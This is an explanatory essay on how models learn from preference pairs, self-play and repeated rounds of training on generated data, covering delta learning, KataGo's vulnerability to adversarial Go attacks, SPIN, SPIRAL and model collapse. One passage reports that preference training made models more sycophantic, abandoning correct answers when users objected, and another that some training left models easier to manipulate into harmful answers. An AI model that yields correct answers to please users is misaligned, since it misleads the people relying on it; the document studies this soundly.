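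Geng and colleagues then tried to improve general ability in the same way. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 57.5, wrote the chosen responses, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averaged 45.8, wrote the rejected ones. DPO raised the learner's average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, with responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, had raised it to 63.0. GPT-4o's labels favoured the larger model's response in 80.5 per cent of the new pairs, and training on those labels instead raised the average to 62.9.

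They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction and its accuracy depends on how closely it aligns with the true direction. If the chosen model has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the true direction and the rejected model 0.1, subtracting the rejected model from the chosen one leaves 0.2 in the right direction, which can help even a student that starts at 0.6. The subtraction also leaves the difference between the two models' errors. In a space with many dimensions, these leftover errors rarely align with the student's own, so most pairs of models are safe to learn from. I expect this to hold less well for language models, which often learn from similar text and so may share errors.

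### What else the difference contains

Reading the chosen responses is therefore a poor way to predict what a model will learn from pairs. When two fixed models write all of them, any consistent difference between the models can become part of the lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature predicts the label. If the feature appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and p_r of the rejected ones, the accuracy is

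½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If a feature appears in 80 per cent of one model's responses and 30 per cent of the other's, it predicts the label 75 per cent of the time, and collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't change that. A feature can also be more common in the chosen model's responses in mathematics and in the rejected model's responses in chat. It then predicts the label in both domains but looks harmless when the two are averaged.

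In pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the Qwen3-4B response was longer 82 per cent of the time. In a dataset with many generators and a judge, the chosen response was longer in only 55 per cent of pairs. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on the judged data raised its average score by 4.80 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

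The learners, generators and training settings all differed from those of Geng and colleagues, so this result may not contradict theirs. The comparison also changed both the number of generators and the way of choosing the better response. Curci and colleagues partly separated these by drawing responses from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge. Three of four learners did better than with single pairs but worse than with the judged data. The fourth did not improve. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

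Blank and colleagues measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, preference training raised this rate from 12 to 32 per cent. Training only on the pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave 35 per cent, and swapping the labels on those pairs gave 0.6 per cent. Both runs used the same text, so the labels must have caused the gap. Across 15 pairs of generators, the trained model tended to give in more often when the ratio between the two generators' own rates was larger (R² = 0.76). But larger models often gave in more, so this correlation can't fully separate the effect of the generators' sycophancy from other effects of size.

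Even the correctness of the answers may matter less than one would expect. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of responses, all written by one other model. The trained model's average score on mathematics rose from about 71.1 per cent to 73.0 when correct answers were preferred to incorrect ones. The other three combinations also raised the score, to at least 71.9, even when incorrect answers were preferred to correct ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also come from the training procedure regardless of the labels, which a run with random labels could test.

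Comparison with ground truth also shows that model size is an imperfect label for the better response. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), checking answers against the correct ones ranked the two responses in only 17.6 to 23.6 per cent of pairs. In most of the others, both responses were wrong. Among the ranked pairs, the larger model's response was better in about 66 per cent of those from reasoning tasks and 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of those from agentic tasks.

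### When the choice reveals the author

Preference pairs can also combine the learner's own text with another model's. If the other model always writes the chosen response and the learner always writes the rejected one, the learner can satisfy the objective by moving away from its own style.

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of preference pairs in six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the first kind, GPT-4o's response was preferred over the learner's own. In the second, the learner wrote both responses and a reward model chose between them. With general prompts, the source of the responses made little difference to benchmark scores. With safety prompts, models trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses were much easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained on pairs they had written themselves. A linear classifier could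 separate GPT-4o's responses from the learner's almost perfectly, and training loss on those pairs fell close to zero within a few steps.

Those two conditions differed in how the labels were assigned as well as in which models wrote the text. A fairer comparison still used the reward model to choose responses, but from a pool written by several models. All six learners were safer than when GPT-4o's response was always chosen, but less safe than when trained on their own pairs. Authorship can still predict the label in a mixed pool if the reward model tends to favour some models' responses.

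Filtering out bad examples may not fix the problem. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a test in which an outside model always wrote the chosen response and the learner always wrote the rejected one. Even after the researchers removed every pair in which the outside response had the lower reward, training worked less well than it did with pairs written entirely by the learner.

Geng and colleagues tried the opposite arrangement, training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own responses over those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. Authorship predicted the label perfectly in both runs, so a model can still improve under that condition. However, it is then hard to tell whether the model improved by avoiding the smaller model's mistakes or by moving away from its style.

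When the learner generates both responses in a pair, authorship can't indicate which one is preferred. But the labels then depend entirely on the judge or reward model, including any preference it has for longer responses. These pairs also can't show how the judge would rate a kind of response that the learner never writes.

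## Self-play and the situations it never reaches

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so self-play on such games removes most doubts about the reward, whereas a judge's scores can be wrong. But because the model plays against itself, its own moves on both sides determine which situations ever arise.

### An opponent that improves with the learner

In self-play for a two-player game, one model plays both sides. After each game, the training algorithm makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable, and the updated model plays itself again. As the model improves, it therefore automatically faces an opponent at its own skill level.

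AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to look ahead. The network learns to propose the moves that the search preferred and to predict who won. The updated network then plays the next games. As the program improves, it stops making certain mistakes, and the positions that follow from them disappear from the data.

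Progress is also hard to measure. A model wins half its games against an exact copy of itself, however strong it is, so developers often test it against earlier versions and convert the results into ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above another has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. Adding up rating gains over many versions assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that a player who beats the previous champion would also beat the champion before that.

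This assumption fails in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the first version of a player chooses rock 60 per cent of the time and the other two moves 20 per cent each. Training against it produces a second version that chooses paper 60 per cent of the time. The second version wins 44 per cent of their games, draws 28 and loses 28. That is a score of 58 per cent, which raises its rating by 56 points. The third version favours scissors and beats the second by the same margin. The fourth favours rock again, so it plays identically to the first and would score 50 per cent against it, although its rating is 168 points higher, which predicts a score of 72 per cent. After thirty rounds the rating has risen by almost 1,700 points, but an opponent who always plays the move that beats the player's favourite still wins 60 per cent of games and loses 20.

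Training against the whole history of past versions can help, and idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Some researchers also expected cycles to matter less among strong players of games like Go. KataGo, then the strongest public Go program, provided a test.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo learned through self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary that played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights.

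Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by luring it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. A simple rule against such passes stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions ("visits") per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games. At ten million visits per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

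Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary is not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attack also sometimes worked on programs that the adversary had never played, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People applied it to other programs far more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs.

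In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This defeated the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues retrained the adversary and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

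| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| The same, May 2024 network | Retrained ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
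| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then cannot make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. The defences made attacks harder. For instance, the newly trained attacker in the sixth row won only 4 per cent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. But no defended program withstood every attacker trained specifically to beat it. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, training on particular blind spots was still under way in 2025.

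### Missing positions or a missing concept

The obvious explanation is a lack of overlap, since KataGo was evaluating positions that its self-play had hardly ever produced. Strong players have little reason to build such rings or to provoke an identical opponent into building them. The first defence fits this explanation, because training on a tiny share of ring positions was enough to stop the original attacker.

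The alternative is that the network cannot represent the concept it needs. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a ring can span much of it. Wu suggested that KataGo had learned a local method for judging whether a group of stones is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it only on its own games, and it was just as vulnerable, so the weakness can arise without convolution.

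A network's architecture still affects how vulnerable it is to the attack, even when the training data are the same. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional and the other also had transformer layers. On 24 games from the original attack, the attacker succeeded 70.4 per cent of the time against the first and 23.9 per cent against the second. However, nobody had retrained the attacker against the second network, and KataGo's defences had also done well until the attacker was retrained.

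The same experiment weakens the case against self-play in particular, because the convolutional network had learned from human games and was still vulnerable. A failure of overlap could still explain this if strong humans also rarely build such rings, but then the gap would come from learning only from good play, whoever the players are.

KataGo probably has at least some ability to represent rings. During the nine rounds of defence, each new version learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95 per cent of games, given enough search. Wang and colleagues also found a few channels deep in KataGo's network that responded differently when a single changed stone broke the ring, and adversarial training altered the same channels. But the defended networks seem to learn each kind of ring separately. An attacker can defeat them again by using a slightly larger ring or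 one with a different group inside it, although humans find all of these about equally easy to handle.

Overlap therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. Two positions that a person would call the same case may be different cases for the network, so that examples of one do not cover the other. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asks whether KataGo has nearly the right concept, with a bug or two, or a huge number of errors that new attackers could keep finding. The results up to 2024 look more like the second, though the first remains possible because attacks have required increasing effort. A sharper test would be to train one network on rings of many shapes and hold one shape back. Failure on the shapes it had practised would suggest a problem with how the network represents rings, while failure only on the new shape would suggest that the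 training data didn't cover enough cases.

### Self-play towards a fixed target

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN). It was the first method for fine-tuning language models to use the name self-play, though it has no game with rules. The model answers prompts from an existing dataset, and training then teaches it to prefer the dataset's response over its own. The updated model writes the next round's rejected responses. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a description of NVIDIA's training toolkit, explains that the loss is the same as in direct preference optimization, with the reference model replaced after each round.

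The formula for the best policy under that loss shows where the process ends. The current model πₜ is both the reference and the writer of the rejected responses, so

πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ πₜ(y | x) × [p_data(y | x)/πₜ(y | x)]^(1/β).

Once the model matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes. Suppose 60 per cent of the dataset's responses use bullet points and 20 per cent of the model's do. With β = 2, each fully optimised round halves the remaining gap in log-odds, so the model's rate rises to 38, 49 and 55 per cent over the first three rounds and continues towards 60. With β = 0.1, a fully optimised round would overshoot and leave a gap nine times as large on the other side, so the method then relies on stopping each round early.

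SPIN's opponent can therefore get no better than the dataset, unlike an opponent in Go. SPIN still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. More ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset brought no improvement or lowered the average, so extra exposure to the data did not cause the gain. But the preferred response again always comes from the dataset and the rejected one from the model, so part of the gain may come from a change of style.

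### A model that sets its own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one part missing. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer. The process can start from a single program that returns its input.

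The model earns a reward for setting a puzzle as well as for solving one. If s is the share of its attempts at the puzzle that succeed, the reward for setting it is 1 − s, except that it is zero when every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. This formula gives the highest reward to puzzles the model can only just solve, although the researchers describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, one success earns 0.875 and four earn 0.5. Because a puzzle even slightly beyond the model's reach earns nothing, the reward keeps the puzzles close to what the model can already sometimes solve.

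The gains in mathematics were large, although the model had practised only on code. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points from 27.5, and its coding variant's average rose by 15.2 points from 23.9. The researchers compare these gains with those of six models that others had trained on human-selected programming problems, which averaged only 0.65 points in mathematics. Four of the six had started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which already scored 37.0 and had less room to improve. The other two started from the coding variant, which makes them a fairer comparison, and gained about 4 points.

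So a general benefit from any training on code is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the instruction-tuned Qwen scored 37.0, close to the self-trained models' 38.4 and 39.1, so ordinary fine-tuning may bring out many of the same abilities. The reward was −0.5 for wrong but well-formatted answers and −1 for badly formatted ones, which teaches the model to present answers clearly. Responses also grew longer during training. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.4 points in mathematics. Qwen models can improve a great deal even under random rewards, so their larger gains may come partly from what they had already learned.

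### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models through self-play on tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a simple trading game. The only reward was the result of the game. Since the first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, they subtracted from each result the running average for that game and seat. If the first player averages +0.4, a win from that seat counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4.

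The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0 to 44.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points. Liu and colleagues made several comparisons to find the cause:

- Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on 25,000 winning games by a much larger model raised the average to only 39.7, so imitating good play does not account for the whole gain.
- Training against an opponent that moved at random made performance collapse.
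- Training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. The learner's win rate against one such opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, climbed from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while the self-play model's win rate against its own recent past stayed between 50 and 53 per cent.

They conclude that the improving opponent forces the model to develop real reasoning. The comparisons suggest that the opponent matters, but they don't isolate reasoning learned from the games. A placebo run would keep the self-play games but decide each winner by coin toss. The random opponent is no substitute, because good moves still win more often against it.

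The prompts also differed. On the two benchmarks of science and general knowledge, only the untrained model's prompts included worked examples. Scores on those two rose by 9.5 and 11.3 points. Training on tic-tac-toe is very unlikely to have taught the model any science, so it must have become better at using or presenting what it already knew.

Response length may also explain the mathematics results. When the researchers removed the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. The score evidently depends heavily on the model continuing to write out its reasoning, whether or not the games improve that reasoning. GPT-4.1 classified 72 per cent of late game records and 71 per cent of mathematics solutions as containing case-by-case analysis. These similar rates could also arise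 if training drew out one general habit that shows up in both.

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) later reran SPIRAL with its official code and did not reproduce its gain on AMC-23, a mathematics competition. The trained model scored 45 per cent and the untrained one 50, whereas SPIRAL had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6. The rerun seems to have been much smaller, since Stratagem's runs took about 30 GPU-hours and SPIRAL's about 200. A five-point gap on a short competition is also only a few problems.

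Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding only wins can teach tricks specific to a game, such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 score how abstract the reasoning in each game was and how it developed, and used the scores to adjust the reward. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60 per cent. However, because the reward now depended partly on GPT-4's scores, the improvement is weaker evidence that winning games teaches good reasoning.

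*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative controls. Language models wrote 26 new games, and a second model independently programmed each one from the same rules as a check. A larger teacher model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games against itself, and smaller models trained on its reasoning and moves before starting their own self-play. The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base, and every condition that included the teacher's reasoning used the same amount of teacher text.

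| Training | Average on 13 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Teacher's moves in the new games, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Teacher's play in SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Teacher's solutions to problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Teacher's play in the new games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Learning to put a move in the required format isn't enough, since the model trained on moves alone got much worse. But that training also taught the model to answer without reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much a clear format helps when the reasoning is kept. Games weren't essential either, because ordinary problems worked almost as well, and for Mistral-Nemo they worked better by 5.8 points. The successful runs all used the larger model's written reasoning. About 1,000 games were enough for nearly all of the benefit, so the training seems to have mostly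 drawn out an ability the model already had.

Self-play added 2.4 of the 19.4 points. In the other three models it added between 0.3 and 2.8, and with SPIRAL's method of computing advantages it added only 0.2 points to Qwen3-4B-Base. Variety helped more, since raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 while holding the number of games fixed lifted the average from 59.1 to 63.5, as one would expect if a few games leave many useful situations out of the data.

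Even within a single game, how well a model plays depends on its opponent. SPIRAL's specialist in the trading game had never trained on Pig, a simple dice game, but beat Gemini 2.0 Flash at it in 98.6 per cent of games. It won only 1.1 per cent against SPIRAL's specialists in tic-tac-toe and poker.

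## Repeated rounds of training, model collapse and iterated distillation

Self-play data omits situations that never come up in play. When models train on one another's output for many rounds, they can also lose things that the original data contained. Each model trains on only a sample of what its predecessor could produce, so a phrase missing from that sample may be missing from every later model too. This is one form of model collapse, though researchers disagree about exactly what the term covers.

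### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The simplest model that can collapse is a normal distribution, which has only a mean μ and a variance σ². Suppose someone draws n numbers from it, fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, throws the numbers away, and repeats the process with the new distribution. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean x̄. Measured from the true mean μ, that average would be σ² in expectation. Measuring from x̄ lowers it by (x̄ − μ)², which has an expected value of σ²/n, so

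E[new variance] = σ² − σ²/n = σ²(1 − 1/n).

After t rounds the expected variance is σ²(1 − 1/n)ᵗ. With n = 100, one round reduces it by only 1 per cent, but 100 rounds reduce it to about 37 per cent of σ².

The other 63 per cent of the original variance becomes variation in the position of the mean. In each round the mean moves by a random amount whose expected square is the current variance divided by n, which is exactly what the variance loses. Repeating the whole chain many times would produce narrow final curves in different places, which together would still cover roughly the original range. Population geneticists call the equivalent process genetic drift, and unlike the changes that the Price equation attributes to selection, it needs no filter.

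The 37 per cent is an average over many chains. The typical chain keeps only about 13 per cent of its variance, but a few keep much more and pull the average up. For the same reason, removing the bias from the variance estimate does not prevent collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) studies a chain in which the true mean is known and only the variance is re-estimated, without bias. The average variance stays at σ² in every round, yet the probability that a given chain's variance is below any fixed positive threshold approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows.

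Increasing the sample size each round can limit the error that builds up. When only the mean is unknown and the variance is 1, each round adds 1 divided by its sample size to the expected squared error. If the first round uses n real samples, doubling the sample every round keeps the total error below 2/n, twice the error from the real data alone. Adding the same number of extra samples each round is not quite enough, because the errors then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Xu and colleagues prove that the sample size must grow faster than linearly, and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased.

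### Replacing the old data or keeping them

Now suppose that nobody throws anything away. Round 1 fits the original data, and every later round adds n new samples to the pool and refits the model to all of it. In round t the new samples make up 1/t of the pool, so they move its mean only 1/t as far, and the expected loss of variance is 1/t² as large:

E[variance after t rounds] = σ²(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(4n))(1 − 1/(9n)) … (1 − 1/(t²n)).

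This product never reaches zero, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only π²/6. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, give its limit as σ² times sin(π/√n)/(π/√n), which is 98.4 per cent of the original variance for n = 100.

Keeping the old data limits the damage but doesn't make the new data useful. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, show that if all new data are synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean settles at π²/6, or about 1.64, times what the first round of real data would give alone, so it would be better to ignore the synthetic data if they could be recognised. If at least half of each new batch is real, the error keeps falling roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. If 75 per cent of each batch is synthetic, the error falls more slowly, and quadrupling the number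 of rounds only halves it.

Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the case where the old data are not kept, in a paper that circulated in 2023 and appeared in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on the previous one's output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises their account as identifying three sources of error: finite samples, a model's limited ability to represent the data, and imperfections in how it learns them.

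Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that data on the internet accumulate. They trained sequences of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data in this experiment were synthetic. The loss on held-out stories rose for every model they tried when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the output was added to the previous data.

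Because the accumulating models also trained on more text, the researchers ran a control in which the replacement datasets grew at the same pace but still contained only the latest model's output. Performance still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data explains only part of the difference. Linear regression shows the same ordering. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds under replacement, grows logarithmically (like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) when the replacement data grow, and stays bounded under accumulation.

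A model can lose detail even when its error stays bounded. In an experiment with generated faces, accumulating data preserved major differences between faces, such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

### Eight definitions of collapse

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some define collapse as a rise in error on real data, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, such as vanishing variance, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of things the real data never contained. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

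The same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another. In the OPT-125M experiment, the models became worse at predicting real text, then recovered somewhat and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Their error did not grow without limit, but later generations also wrote text that the original model would never have produced, which Shumailov and colleagues counted as collapse. In another case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. Its developers said it had collapsed, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

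Even for a normal distribution, whether the error diverges depends on how the variance is estimated. The unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1, keeps the expected variance at σ². The mean therefore keeps moving in steps of the same expected squared size, and its expected squared distance from the original mean grows without limit. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, the steps shrink and that distance never exceeds σ². With either estimate, the variance of almost every individual chain shrinks towards zero.

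*Position* concludes that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on developers deleting all earlier data, which they don't do, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more attention. Schaeffer was also a leading author of the accumulation paper, so the two papers are not independent. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) applies a stricter standard and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its theory, performance remains worse than with real data alone unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. These results are compatible because error can stay bounded while remaining permanently higher than it would be with real data alone.

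By 2026 developers had trained several generations of models on large amounts of generated text, and the models had kept improving, so such text evidently does not automatically cause collapse. Theory has moved on to groups of models that learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents them as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. Human data and models that no longer change both count as stable sources. In one example, a model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second model trains on both a stable source and the collapsing model's output, and it also collapses, under a definition that compares it with a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer using iterated distillation therefore needs to know where the teacher's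 data came from as well as the student's.

### Where a long chain ends

In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved a result about chains of learners that has become central to this subject. They were studying how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) restates the result and applies it to GPT-4.

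All the learners share a *prior* p(h), the probability they give each hypothesis h before seeing any data. Each learner sees data d from its predecessor and samples a hypothesis h from its posterior, p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h)p(h). It then generates data from p(d | h) for the next learner. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h converges to p(h), whatever data the first learner saw.

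To see why, suppose one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h). Its hypothesis and the data it produces then have the joint distribution p(h)p(d | h). The next learner draws its hypothesis from p(h | d), the conditional distribution given by that joint distribution, so its hypothesis also has the distribution p(h). The chain therefore stays at the prior once it reaches it, and it converges to the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

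For example, suppose that learners consider two possible styles, one that uses bullet points in 80 per cent of answers and one that uses them in 20 per cent. Their prior gives the first style a probability of 30 per cent, and each learner sees a single answer. If the original writer used the first style, the probability that a learner adopts it is 52 per cent in the first generation, then 37, 32 and 31 per cent in the next three. If the original writer used the second style, the figures are 20, 27, 29 and 30 per cent. By the fourth generation, the original writer's style makes almost no difference to the probability.

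More data slow the convergence without changing the endpoint. If every learner sees ten answers, the two chains are still at 70 and 13 per cent after ten generations. The endpoint does depend on how learners choose a hypothesis. Learners who see one answer and always pick the more probable style end up with the bullet-heavy style half of the time, compared with 30 per cent for learners who sample.

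Zhu and Griffiths used such chains to measure GPT-4's priors. In one task, the model was given ten coin flips and estimated the probability of heads. The next ten flips came from a coin with that probability. Across 100 chains, the estimates drifted from starting points of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 towards 0 or 1, much as people's estimates do. GPT-4's weights did not change in these experiments. Fine-tuning is at best a rough approximation to drawing from a posterior, so the theorem suggests what might happen over many rounds of training but does not prove that it will.

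A related effect occurs without randomness. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, study a learner that fits a function to data under a penalty for complexity, then repeatedly fits a new function to its own predictions. Each round restricts the solution to fewer of the basic patterns from which the learner builds functions. In a simplified version with a constant penalty, if each round retains 90 per cent of a strong pattern and 50 per cent of a weak one, then 59 per cent of the strong pattern and 3 per cent of the weak one remain after five rounds. Mobahi and colleagues find that the first few rounds can reduce overfitting, because weak patterns are often noise, but further rounds make the fit too simple.

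In all these cases, a chain's behaviour depends less and less on the original data as the rounds continue. If a model uses a certain phrase constantly after many rounds of self-training, the phrase may reflect what this kind of model learns easily more than anything its developers put into the data.

### Ten generations with three filters

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested these ideas on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on that text to produce the next model. Every copy started from the same weights, as in the owl chains of subliminal learning, so changes could pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

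The experiment compared three filters, which kept all the passages, a random 70 per cent, or the best 70 per cent. A larger model, Llama-2-13B, chose the best passages by testing whether a reader could answer questions about them, whether they were consistent, and whether they could be summarised faithfully.

The random filter is a control. It removes exactly as much text as the quality filter but picks the passages at random. If both filters had helped equally, the benefit would have come from discarding text rather than from choosing which text to discard. The results below are for Llama-2-7B.

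| Measure | At the start | No filter, generation 10 | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic link between form and meaning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on COGS, a test of combining familiar words and structures in new ways | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Regular forms in a test set of verbs | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The random filter made almost no difference. Without a useful filter, models increasingly wrote forms such as "wringed" for "wrung", and rare grammatical constructions lost far more of their variety than common ones.

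Guo and colleagues consider it decisive that, without a filter, the link between form and meaning first strengthened, from 0.41 to 0.47 in the third generation, and then weakened. They argue that ordinary model collapse predicts a steady decline, while theories of cultural evolution predict a rise and then a fall when learners need a simple language but nobody needs to communicate with it. However, Mobahi and colleagues also predict early improvement followed by decline, without reference to communication, so the pattern is less distinctive than the paper suggests.

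The researchers repeated the chain with artificial, perfectly regular starting text to rule out the possibility that the early rise came from removing noise in the original text. The chain ended in nearly the same place (0.33 against 0.31), which they interpret as convergence to the model's prior. But in the algorithm they describe, the untouched base model writes the first generation and no model trains on the starting text, so that text could affect the chain only through the prompts. Two chains that share a base model and differ only in their prompts might well end up alike even if the theorem did not apply.

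The benefit of the quality filter is better supported, although the researchers measured most properties on the text that remained after filtering. A filter that favours well-formed passages would raise those scores even if the model had not changed. COGS tests the model itself, and the quality filter has a large advantage there too. This doesn't show that communication is what matters, because the filter also introduced a second model's judgment. Replacing the Llama judge with Flan-T5-XL, a model from another family, gave nearly the same result for form and meaning, so a quirk of the Llama judge is unlikely to explain the benefit. A more direct test would use a filter that selects equally strictly for something irrelevant to communication, such as length.

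The paper reports that all five of its predictions came true with very large effects. With five runs per condition, this mainly shows that the procedure gives similar results each time. One of the predictions seems to have the wrong direction. The researchers treat a fall in the Zipf exponent, from 1.07 to 0.82, as a sign that the vocabulary is narrowing, but a lower exponent ordinarily means that word frequencies have become more even.

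### Selection repeated over many rounds

The random filter has little effect because it accepts everything with equal probability. A filter with preferences applies them again in every round. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model users who choose a favourite from several generated images, with the next model training only on the favourites. If r(x) is the reward that best explains the users' choices and they choose from a very large number of candidates, then t rounds give

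pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(t·r(x)).

This is the formula for the optimal policy in direct preference optimization, with the starting model as the reference and a drift penalty of β = 1/t. So users who only pick images they like are doing a kind of reinforcement learning, with a penalty that weakens each round.

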